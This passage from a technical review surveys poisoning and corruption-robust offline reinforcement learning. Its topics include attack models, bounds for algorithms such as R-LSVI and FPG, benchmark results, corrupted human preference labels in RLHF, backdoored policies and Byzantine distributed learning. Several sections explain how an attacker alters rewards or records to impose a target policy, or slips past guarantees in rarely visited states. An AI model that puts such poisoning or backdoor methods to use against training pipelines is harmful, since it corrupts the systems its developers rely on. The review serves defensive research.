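For example, a one-step problem might have two arms and 1,000 records. Arm one has 100 records, all with a reward of 1. Arm two has 900, half with a reward of 1 and half with 0. If the data is clean, arm one always gives a reward of 1 and is better by 1/2. But if an adversary controls 10% of the data, it may have changed all 100 of arm one's rewards from 0 to 1. In that case, arm one may always give 0, which would make arm two better by 1/2, even though the dataset is the same.

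An algorithm that finds the best policy when given enough clean data has to choose arm one. It then loses 1/2 in the corrupted case, even though arm two makes up 90% of the records and κ for the right policy is only about 1.1. The same loss occurs with rarer corruption, such as ε = 0.001, if arm one makes up 0.1% of the data. By the theorem, for every ε up to 1/2 there is an environment in which such an algorithm loses at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4.

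A designer who knows ε can choose which mistake to risk but still cannot tell which case is true. Given ε = 0.1, the simplified bonus is √(0.1/0.1) = 1 for arm one and √(0.1/0.9) = 0.33 for arm two. R-LSVI would choose arm two, and lose 1/2 if the data was clean. A designer who sets ε too high therefore gives up good actions that the data collectors rarely tried.

The example is consistent with the result for full coverage. Both arms appear in the data, so ξ is 0.1, but ε/ξ is then 1, so the theorem allows an error as large as the whole range of rewards.

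An online learner avoids this problem because it can collect more evidence about arm one. If it tries each arm 500 times and the adversary controls 100 of the 1,000 rounds, the adversary can shift the difference between the two averages by at most 0.2. The true difference is 0.5, so the learner still picks the better arm without knowing ε. FPG's reset distribution similarly guarantees that the important actions come up often enough.

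### Better rates and larger feature spaces

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended the theory beyond linear models. They measure the total amount of corruption, ζ, instead of the number of corrupted records. Their adversary acts while the data is collected, so one false transition can affect the rest of an episode. Their algorithm gives less weight to records from poorly explored parts of the feature space, where a false record can do the most harm. It computes the weights repeatedly because each record's uncertainty depends on the weights of the others.

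For linear MDPs, the corruption term is of order dζ/n, where n is the number of episodes, and a lower bound in the same paper matches it. With d = 50, ζ = 200 and n = 100,000, dζ/n is 0.1, while an episode's total reward is at most 1. However, this rate requires data that explore all directions well, and R-LSVI's bound was already linear in ε under similar conditions. With weaker coverage, the bound of Ye and colleagues contains a coefficient that depends on the algorithm's own weights.

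The algorithm also requires ζ as an input, and Ye and colleagues list handling an unknown ζ as an open problem. They suggest a default setting that does not require ζ and works if ζ grows no faster than √n, but this condition rules out datasets in which a constant share of episodes is seriously corrupted.

When there are more features than records, as can happen with representations from deep networks, R-LSVI's guarantees are empty even on clean data. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume that only s of the d features matter, without assuming which ones. They found that a separate penalty for each state-action pair becomes far too large, because it has to allow for every possible choice of relevant features. They instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and is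 pessimistic without these separate penalties.

Its corruption term is of order H³√(sκε), where s is the number of features that matter. The comparable bound for R-LSVI has d, the total number of features, in place of s. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the new term is about 32 times smaller. That result depends on a regression method that is too slow to run in general, and a faster method has a larger error. The algorithm still uses the value of ε.

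### Tests with neural networks

The 2022 paper has no experiments beyond the simulation of the bonus. Ye and colleagues built a neural-network version of their own method, which weights each record according to the disagreement among ten Q networks. They tested it on three simulated robots with random and adversarial changes to rewards or transitions. Its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG, the same method without the weights. It still did badly in some cases, such as Half-Cheetah with adversarial reward corruption, where its return was 1,017, compared with about 7,300 under random reward corruption.

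A broader comparison by Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, suggests that ordinary pessimism is a poor defense. They corrupted 30% of the records for the same three robots by changing states, actions, rewards or next states. The table shows the average share of their clean-data scores that the methods lost, and their remaining scores under random corruption, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

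| Method | Loss, random corruption | Loss, adversarial corruption | Score, random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC (pessimistic) | 68.5% | 71.2% | 23.5 |
| MSG (pessimistic) | 61.5% | 69.9% | 17.0 |
| Behavior cloning (pure imitation) | 0.4% | 13.4% | 23.7 |
| IQL (weighted imitation) | 31.2% | 46.0% | 43.6 |
| RIQL (robust version of IQL) | 17.0% | 22.0% | 60.0 |

EDAC and MSG penalize actions on which their networks disagree, but the size of that penalty is not set according to ε, so their failure is not evidence against R-LSVI's bonus. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) imitates the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. Yang and colleagues noticed that false next states produce a few extreme value targets, which ruin IQL's regression. RIQL limits their influence with the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors.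 It also normalizes the states and uses a low quantile of several value estimates, which penalizes doubtful records inside the dataset. With false next states on the Hopper robot, IQL scored 1.3 and RIQL scored 51.5.

Yang and colleagues also prove that corruption changes IQL's result by an amount of order √(ζ/N), where N is the number of records. IQL does not take ζ as an input. Their finding is compatible with the impossibility theorem because they compare the learned policy with the one IQL would have learned from clean data, which may be far from the best policy.

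RIQL has since become a standard baseline. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that RIQL still loses much of its performance when states, or several elements at once, are corrupt. Training that favors flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the network's weights have little effect, improved both IQL and RIQL. In *ADG* (2025), a diffusion model finds suspicious records and repairs them before learning starts. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) covers the case where corruption continues after the agent begins to collect its own data. Its method beat an extension of RIQL by about 31% on large maze tasks.

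Results also depend on how much of the data is bad. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) describes tests in which 20% to 40% of the collected actions were replaced with random ones. On a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the milder levels, and the new method did better at 40%. Random corruption is an easier test than corruption chosen by an adversary who has read the dataset, and none of these benchmark results comes with a guarantee against such an adversary.

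### Corrupted human preferences

Developers of language models often learn rewards from people's comparisons of two outputs, and some of those people may be careless or hostile. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies a dataset of paired episodes, each pair labeled with a human preference. An adversary may alter a share ε of the pairs. The method first fits a reward model to the share 1 − ε of pairs that it explains best, then uses a robust offline algorithm to find a policy for the learned rewards.

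With full coverage, one run of R-LSVI is enough, and the optimality gap is almost proportional to ε. With partial coverage, the method has to search for a policy that does well under every plausible reward model. R-LSVI supplies only a policy and an inexact estimate of its value, and searching with such estimates worsens the rate to ε^(1/4). The search also takes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs, or about 3 trillion for H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Mandal and colleagues therefore designed another offline algorithm that also estimates how the value changes with the rewards. Under a different coverage condition, it restores the √ε rate with far fewer runs. All these methods take ε as an input.

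Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, found the same pattern when several agents each have their own preferences. They measure loss by how much the agents could gain by changing their policies one at a time. This loss is almost proportional to ε with full coverage, and of order √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it.

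Even online methods often assume a known limit on corruption. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) let an adversary flip up to C preference labels after seeing them, and give the learner an upper bound on C. Like Ye and colleagues, they give less weight to comparisons in poorly explored directions. The corruption term in the regret grows linearly with C and with d, and is inversely proportional to the share of worst episodes that the agent optimizes. It is therefore ten times larger for an agent that optimizes only its worst 10% of episodes than for one that optimizes the average.

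## Do the guarantees cover the attacks that Zhu's group described?

The guarantees mostly do not cover those attacks. The attack papers and the defense papers limit the attacker in different ways and measure success differently.

| Paper | Records the attacker may change | Size of each change | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2019 (attack) | All | Total kept as small as possible | Learner adopts the target policy |
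| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 (attack) | All | At most Δ | Agent follows the target policy, and soon |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 (defense) | A share ε of episodes | Unlimited | Small optimality gap |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 (defense) | A share ε of tuples | Unlimited | Small optimality gap |

### Many small changes or a few large ones

An attack that slightly alters every reward corrupts 100% of the records. In the defense papers' notation, ε is then 1, and the bounds for FPG and R-LSVI guarantee nothing. The 2020 safety threshold covers attacks whose changes are small enough. But neither the bounds nor the threshold covers the smallest attack on the four-tuple dataset, because it changes each reward by 1 and the threshold there is 0.05.

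Changes just above the threshold can alter the policy there. Suppose an attacker lowers the reward for staying in A by 0.06 and raises the rewards for leaving A and for staying in B by 0.06 each. Moving to B and staying there then appears to be worth 9.6, while staying in A appears to be worth 9.4. The agent therefore leaves A, and its true return falls from 10 to 9.

Attacks of this kind can do only limited damage to the total reward. If no reward in a fixed dataset changes by more than Δ, the estimated value of any policy changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best on the corrupted data can therefore fall short of the one that looked best on clean data by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 1.2 in this example. For the original attack, Δ = 1 and the bound is 20, which is too large to rule anything out. Under that attack, the agent does lose its whole return of 10.

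Some later bounds for offline learning come closer to covering small, widespread changes. Ye and colleagues' bounds, for example, depend on the total amount of corruption, which is moderate when every record changes only slightly.

### Losing little reward but learning the wrong action

In their 2020 attack paper, Zhang and colleagues allow the target policy to be partial, so the attacker can specify actions in some states and be indifferent about the rest. They note that many attackers would care about only a few states. The defenses bound the optimality gap, which weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the state where it occurs. An attacker could therefore still choose the agent's action in a rarely visited state even when the gap is small. This is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in either defense paper.

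With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a mistake can lower the agent's discounted return by at most 10. If the agent reaches a certain state in one episode in 1,000, the worst mistake there adds at most 0.01 to the gap. For ε = 0.01, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.05, so even an ideal guarantee would not rule out this mistake.

An adversary who controls 1% of the episodes can also rewrite every episode that reaches such a state. In a tabular environment, the agent then has no uncorrupted data about what to do there. A reset distribution helps if it starts enough episodes in that state, but the designer has to know in advance that the state matters.

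The 2020 safety threshold, by contrast, protects the agent's action in every state. Zhang and colleagues also give a second threshold for a given target policy, equal to (1 − γ)/2 times the largest amount by which the best action beats the target action in any state. If that largest amount is 5, the threshold is 0.25 at γ = 0.9. An attacker whose Δ is below this threshold cannot permanently teach the agent the whole target policy, though the agent may still learn some wrong actions.

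Backdoors are an extreme case of the same problem. A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in its observations. If the trigger never appears in the uncorrupted environment, the backdoor adds nothing to the optimality gap. Defenses against backdoors are a separate line of research, which includes *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* by Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defense that works while the agent is in use, cites that paper.

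### How hard did the experiments test the defense?

There are no theorems for neural networks, so the evidence comes from experiments and is only as convincing as the attacks they use. The attack on the simulated robots had one adjustable parameter, the factor δ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that finding optimal attacks on deep reinforcement learners was still an open problem.

Their 2020 experiments show that a weak attack can make an agent look safer than it is. The researchers trained TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to attack a Q-learning agent. When TD3 started from scratch, it failed to impose all the target actions in any of four tests. When it started from an attack that the researchers had designed by hand, it succeeded. On one 10 × 10 grid it needed about 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

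The 2021 tests do not show how FPG would do against an attacker who designs false episodes to get past the neural version of the filter, though it may well withstand stronger attacks than the one tested.

### Using the attacker's economy against it

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) allows the attacker to change every reward by any amount. It assumes, however, that the attacker makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean norm, that puts the target policy ahead of all other deterministic policies by a chosen margin.

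Such an attack leaves a trace, because any alternative that the attacker had to make less attractive ends up worse than the target policy by exactly the margin. A larger difference would have required larger changes to the data. In the four-tuple example, staying is worse than moving by exactly 1 in both states after the attack.

The defender sees the altered rewards and knows the transition probabilities. It cannot recover the true rewards, but it can infer from the exact ties the directions in which the attacker may have moved them. It considers only policies whose score could not fall if the attack were undone, and picks the one with the highest score under the altered rewards. That score is a guaranteed minimum for the policy's true score. In a four-state example, the average true reward per step was −0.42 for the attacker's policy, 0.03 for the defense policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

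How much the defense helps depends on the environment. If actions don't affect which states the agent visits, the loss is at most half what it would be without a defense, plus the defense policy's loss under the altered rewards. In less favorable environments, the defense policy can do worse than the attacker's.

The designer must also set an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the agent adopts the attacker's policy. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent may abandon a policy that is actually the best. The designer cannot tell from the rewards which case applies, much as an offline learner cannot tell how much of its data to distrust. An attacker who expects this defense can choose a larger margin, but this requires larger changes to the rewards. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defense because it hides the exact ties.

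### Defense as a game

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan, Wu and colleagues, including Zhu, object that a victim cannot realistically know the attacker's exact algorithm. They also write that the earlier defense cannot be computed efficiently, but Banihashem and colleagues reduce it to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. McMahan, Wu and colleagues instead require the agent to do as well as possible against the worst attack from a known set.

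The set of manipulations can include changes to the environment's actual state, what the agent observes, the action that reaches the environment, and the reward the agent receives. The attacker is limited to changes that are possible or inconspicuous at each moment, but it can act any number of times. It may aim to minimize the agent's reward or to make the agent take particular actions.

Finding the best attack on an agent with a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker treats the agent and the environment together as one larger MDP, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The defender's problem is a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses its best response.

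If the attacker can falsify observations, the agent can't be certain which state it is in. Finding even an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard in this case, so no efficient general method is known. The problem is much easier without false observations. In a fully observable environment with episodes of fixed length and a finite set of possible rewards, the agent can work backward from the last step. At each step, it calculates the attacker's best response to each action and picks the action with the best result. Acting randomly doesn't help, because the attacker sees each action before responding.

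McMahan and colleagues illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3 points in 20 steps. The attacker can intervene only in two unmonitored corner regions. Against the undefended policy, the attacker can reduce the score to −100 by falsifying observations, to 0 by changing the agent's position, and to −160 by changing its actions. The defended policy takes a route between the two regions and still earns 3. This example is favorable because a safe route of the same length exists. If the attacker can intervene everywhere, even the best defense may earn very little, and the researchers recommend better detection to narrow the attacker's options.

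This result is about the rewards the agent receives while the attack continues, whereas the optimality gap of FPG and R-LSVI measures how the learned policy performs in the clean environment. The result therefore does not replace the guarantees for corrupted training data.

### When the learner knows who sent each record

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Zhu also co-wrote, considers a central server that learns from many agents. A share α of the agents is dishonest and can work together and report anything, which computer scientists call Byzantine behavior. Because the server knows which agent sent each record, it can remove the error that more data could not remove before.

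Suppose 100 agents report rewards for the same action, with a noise level of 1, and 10 of them are dishonest. If the server pools all the records, the dishonest agents can shift its estimate by an amount of order 0.1, no matter how much data it collects. The server can instead compare the agents' averages. Honest agents' averages move closer together as data accumulate, and with 10,000 records each, they typically differ from the true mean by about 0.01. A dishonest agent has to report an average in nearly the same range or the server will ignore it. The remaining error is of order 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

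The algorithm, Weighted-Clique, calculates a confidence interval around each agent's average and finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a point. It then averages that group's reports, giving more weight to agents with more data. A dishonest agent could claim to have an enormous dataset, so the algorithm first caps the size of the largest 2α fraction of batches. As a result, a few honest agents with very large datasets contribute less than they could. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable.

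They build an online and an offline learning algorithm on this estimator. In the online version, all honest agents follow the same policy, and an agent asks for an update only when its number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled. The number of updates therefore grows logarithmically with training time. The agents send summaries instead of raw records, which also protects their privacy. The online guarantee holds only if at most slightly less than a third of the agents are dishonest. The estimator takes α as an input.

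Knowing which agent supplied the data also helps in rarely visited states. For each state-action pair, the estimator needs data from more than a fraction 2α of the agents, which means at least 21 of the 100 in this example. Once that many have reported, the 10 dishonest agents cannot control all the evidence about the pair, whereas an adversary who is free to choose which episodes to corrupt can. This protection depends on agents having fixed identities, so it would fail if one attacker could create any number of new accounts.

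### Environments that are expensive to poison

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask how far the environment itself protects an ordinary learner. For linear MDPs, they test this by searching for a false reward function that is linear in the features and meets three conditions. The target action must beat every other action by a positive margin in each state that the target policy visits, the rewards for the target actions must stay the same, and the false reward function must stay within a fixed bound. Finding the largest possible margin is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve when the environment is finite.

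If the margin is positive, the total amount of corruption the attacker needs grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a no-regret learner, whose average loss per episode shrinks toward zero, does this less and less often.

A one-step problem with three actions shows how the margin can fail to be positive. Suppose the features of the third action are the average of the features of the first two. Its reward must then be the average of their rewards, so it cannot exceed both. An attacker who lowers the rewards of the first two actions also lowers the learner's estimate for the third. To make the third action look best, the attacker would have to keep changing that action's own reward. The proof that attacks with little total corruption fail in such environments uses one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, which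 fits linear value estimates and adds a bonus for exploration.

For table-like environments with a limit Δ on each change, the paper states that the largest margin is 2/(1 + γ) times the difference between Δ and the upper threshold from 2020. This formula cannot be exact, because it gives a negative margin for the five-state chain at Δ = 0.1, where attacks succeeded in the 2020 experiments. But the 2020 construction shows that the margin is at least as large as the formula gives.

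To test their prediction, the researchers trained neural networks to represent three simulated control tasks as linear MDPs. Training is random, so different runs on the same task produced some representations that tested as vulnerable and others that tested as robust. The researchers attacked 100 of each kind per task, for up to 20,000 episodes. The victim showed the attacker's intended behavior in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and 7% to 12% of the robust ones.

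These results suggest that the features a learner uses can matter as much as the task. They also make the test harder to rely on. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the test's result for a learned representation may not hold for the original environment. In artificial linear MDPs with a margin near zero, strong noise in the reward parameters reduced the test's accuracy from 98% to 60%. Even slight noise in the features often reversed the test's result.

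The test does not guarantee protection against an adversary who corrupts a constant share of the episodes. "Robust" means that a successful attack requires an amount of corruption proportional to the number of episodes. An adversary who controls 1% of the episodes can increase the corruption in that proportion. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so 1% may or may not be enough for an attack to succeed.

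A "vulnerable" verdict also does not contradict the guarantee for FPG. The attack needs little corruption because the learner gradually stops trying the actions that the attacker penalizes. FPG's reset distribution keeps starting episodes with important actions, including ones that look bad, so the attacker would have to keep corrupting them and would eventually exceed a small ε. The drawback is that the agent spends part of its training on actions that may really be bad.
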